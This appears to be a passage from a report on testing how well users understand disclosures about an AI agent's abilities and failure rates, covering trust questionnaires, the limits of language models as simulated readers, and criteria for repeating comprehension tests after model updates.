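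Trust questionnaires may not measure just one thing. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the most widely used one on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The results didn't support the idea that all its items measure the same quality.

The skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues had the opposite problem. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. The three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so people barely distinguished between them. A separate 30-item trust scale was less sensitive than these ratings to what people had read. Once the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds, including their general tendency to trust AI, what people had read no longer made a significant difference on that scale. A developer using the scale to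 test a disclosure might conclude that the disclosure had no effect.

However, *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of how competently people use generative AI, describes work by McGrath and others on a 12-item trust scale and a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers made the AI more or less trustworthy, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), general trust and people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy both predicted actual delegation.

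So a trust score can help predict how much people will hand over to an agent, but the developer can't use it to judge whether that is too much. Beliefs about accuracy are more useful because the developer can compare them with the measured rate, as with Rosa's question.

A single average score can also hide differences between tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the risk cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. They made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but had no significant effect on that preference when the task was emotional companionship.

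If the developer wants a trust score to compare its results with other studies, it should collect the score at the end. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) point to the "question-behaviour effect", in which answering a questionnaire changes what people do next.

### Language models as stand-in readers

The evidence so far supports using language models to improve a draft disclosure, but not to decide whether it passes the test, even though a developer could ask a model to play 600 readers and have the results within the hour.

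In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability, such as "unlikely" and "almost certain". The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave higher probabilities for most of them. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. A simulated panel could therefore overestimate a risk where human readers wouldn't. The study tested only single expressions, so it can't show how models would read a whole disclosure.

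Models can also get the size of an effect wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026), models given the same survey experiment as people reproduced the direction of several effects but didn't consistently match their size. Matching the direction might be enough to choose between two drafts, but not to decide whether a disclosure meets a pass mark, because that result can depend on whether 171 or 172 people answer correctly.

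Simulated readers are least reliable at predicting how particular groups will respond, which is what the developer would most like to use them for. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on questions from two large surveys, with the models playing people of a given age, sex, education and so on. None of the models predicted individuals' answers better than the strongest simple statistical method based on the same demographic facts.

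The models also gave stereotyped answers. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Larger models did no better. These surveys asked about attitudes, which have no right answer, so comprehension might be easier to simulate. But a model that exaggerates differences between groups could show a literacy gap that doesn't exist or make a real one look much bigger.

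*LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) explains why limited literacy is hard for a model to imitate. A person with limited literacy is uncertain because the text is too hard for them, whereas a model told to play that person produces hesitant language because such language accompanies descriptions of difficulty in its training data. The model may therefore express confusion about sentences the real reader would understand, and show no difficulty with sentences that reader couldn't follow.

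Developers can still use a model to find problems before the test. If a capable model can't find the spending limit in the disclosure, the limit is probably missing or badly worded. A correct answer is much weaker evidence that the wording is clear, since the model could probably answer all five questions from a text that most people would find unreadable. The developer can also ask the model for ten ways to misread each sentence and check the plausible ones with a few human readers.

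### What is harder than testing a drug label

A drug has a short list of approved uses, but people can ask an agent for almost anything. Some of the scenario questions should therefore involve tasks that the disclosure never mentions, because readers who understand its examples may still have wrong expectations about other tasks. The example disclosure mentions emails and purchases, but a reader may not realize that the assistant will send an email without asking when told "Cancel my gym membership." The developer could draw the scenarios at random from real tasks, with users' permission, which would also keep the developer from choosing easy ones.

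Each combination of user settings needs its own version of the disclosure. If the assistant has two email settings and four spending limits, that makes eight versions, and testing each on 300 people would take 2,400 readers. It is more practical to run the full test on the default version and try the others on about 20 people each, as European drug companies do with their leaflets.

Readers also bring habits from other products. Someone used to a chatbot may assume that nothing happens until they copy the answer somewhere, while someone used to an agent that always asks before acting may wrongly expect this one to ask too. General experience with AI is a poor guide to which habits a reader has. All 20 participants in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of how students trust and control an AI agent, had used ChatGPT, but only 12 had used tools that act on a user's behalf, mostly just a few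 times. The example developer should recruit people with and without experience of agents and report their scores separately.

Model updates cause a different kind of error. If an update raises the assistant's failure rate from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100, a user who remembers the old figure has an interpretation error of −0.6, even though they read the original disclosure correctly.

### When to test again

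The FDA may require a new comprehension study when a company proposes a new use, a new group of patients, a new strength or a substantive change to the label. These translate fairly well to agents, but the list has no equivalent of a model update, because a pill doesn't change after someone has bought it. The following triggers are also a proposal:

| What changes | What the developer repeats |
|---|---|
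| The underlying model | The 2,000 test tasks for the agent, without any readers |
| The failure rate doubles or halves | Rosa's question, with the new figures in the text |
| The assistant gets a new tool, such as access to a bank account | The whole test |
| The assistant starts doing something without asking, or a default limit changes | Anna's and Lena's questions |
| The developer offers the assistant to a new group, such as teenagers | The whole test, with that group |
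| The developer rewords a fact | The question about that fact, with new readers |
| Several users complain after the same misunderstanding | The question about that fact, after rewording |

A doubling is a sensible threshold because the developer can't reliably detect a much smaller increase with 2,000 tasks. A rise from 20 failures to 28 could easily be chance, but a rise to 40 probably isn't. The developer can't wait for such evidence when failures are rare but severe. If the agent sends two or three private messages to the wrong person after an update, compared with one before, the developer should investigate each case.

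Developers may release new models faster than they can recruit 300 readers. They can test the likelihood sentence with several rates from the start, such as 3, 10 and 40 mistakes in every 1,000 tasks, using a separate group of readers for each rate. If enough readers in every group come within a factor of three of the rate they were shown, the developer can put a new figure into the sentence on the day of an update, as long as the figure is between the lowest and highest rates tested.
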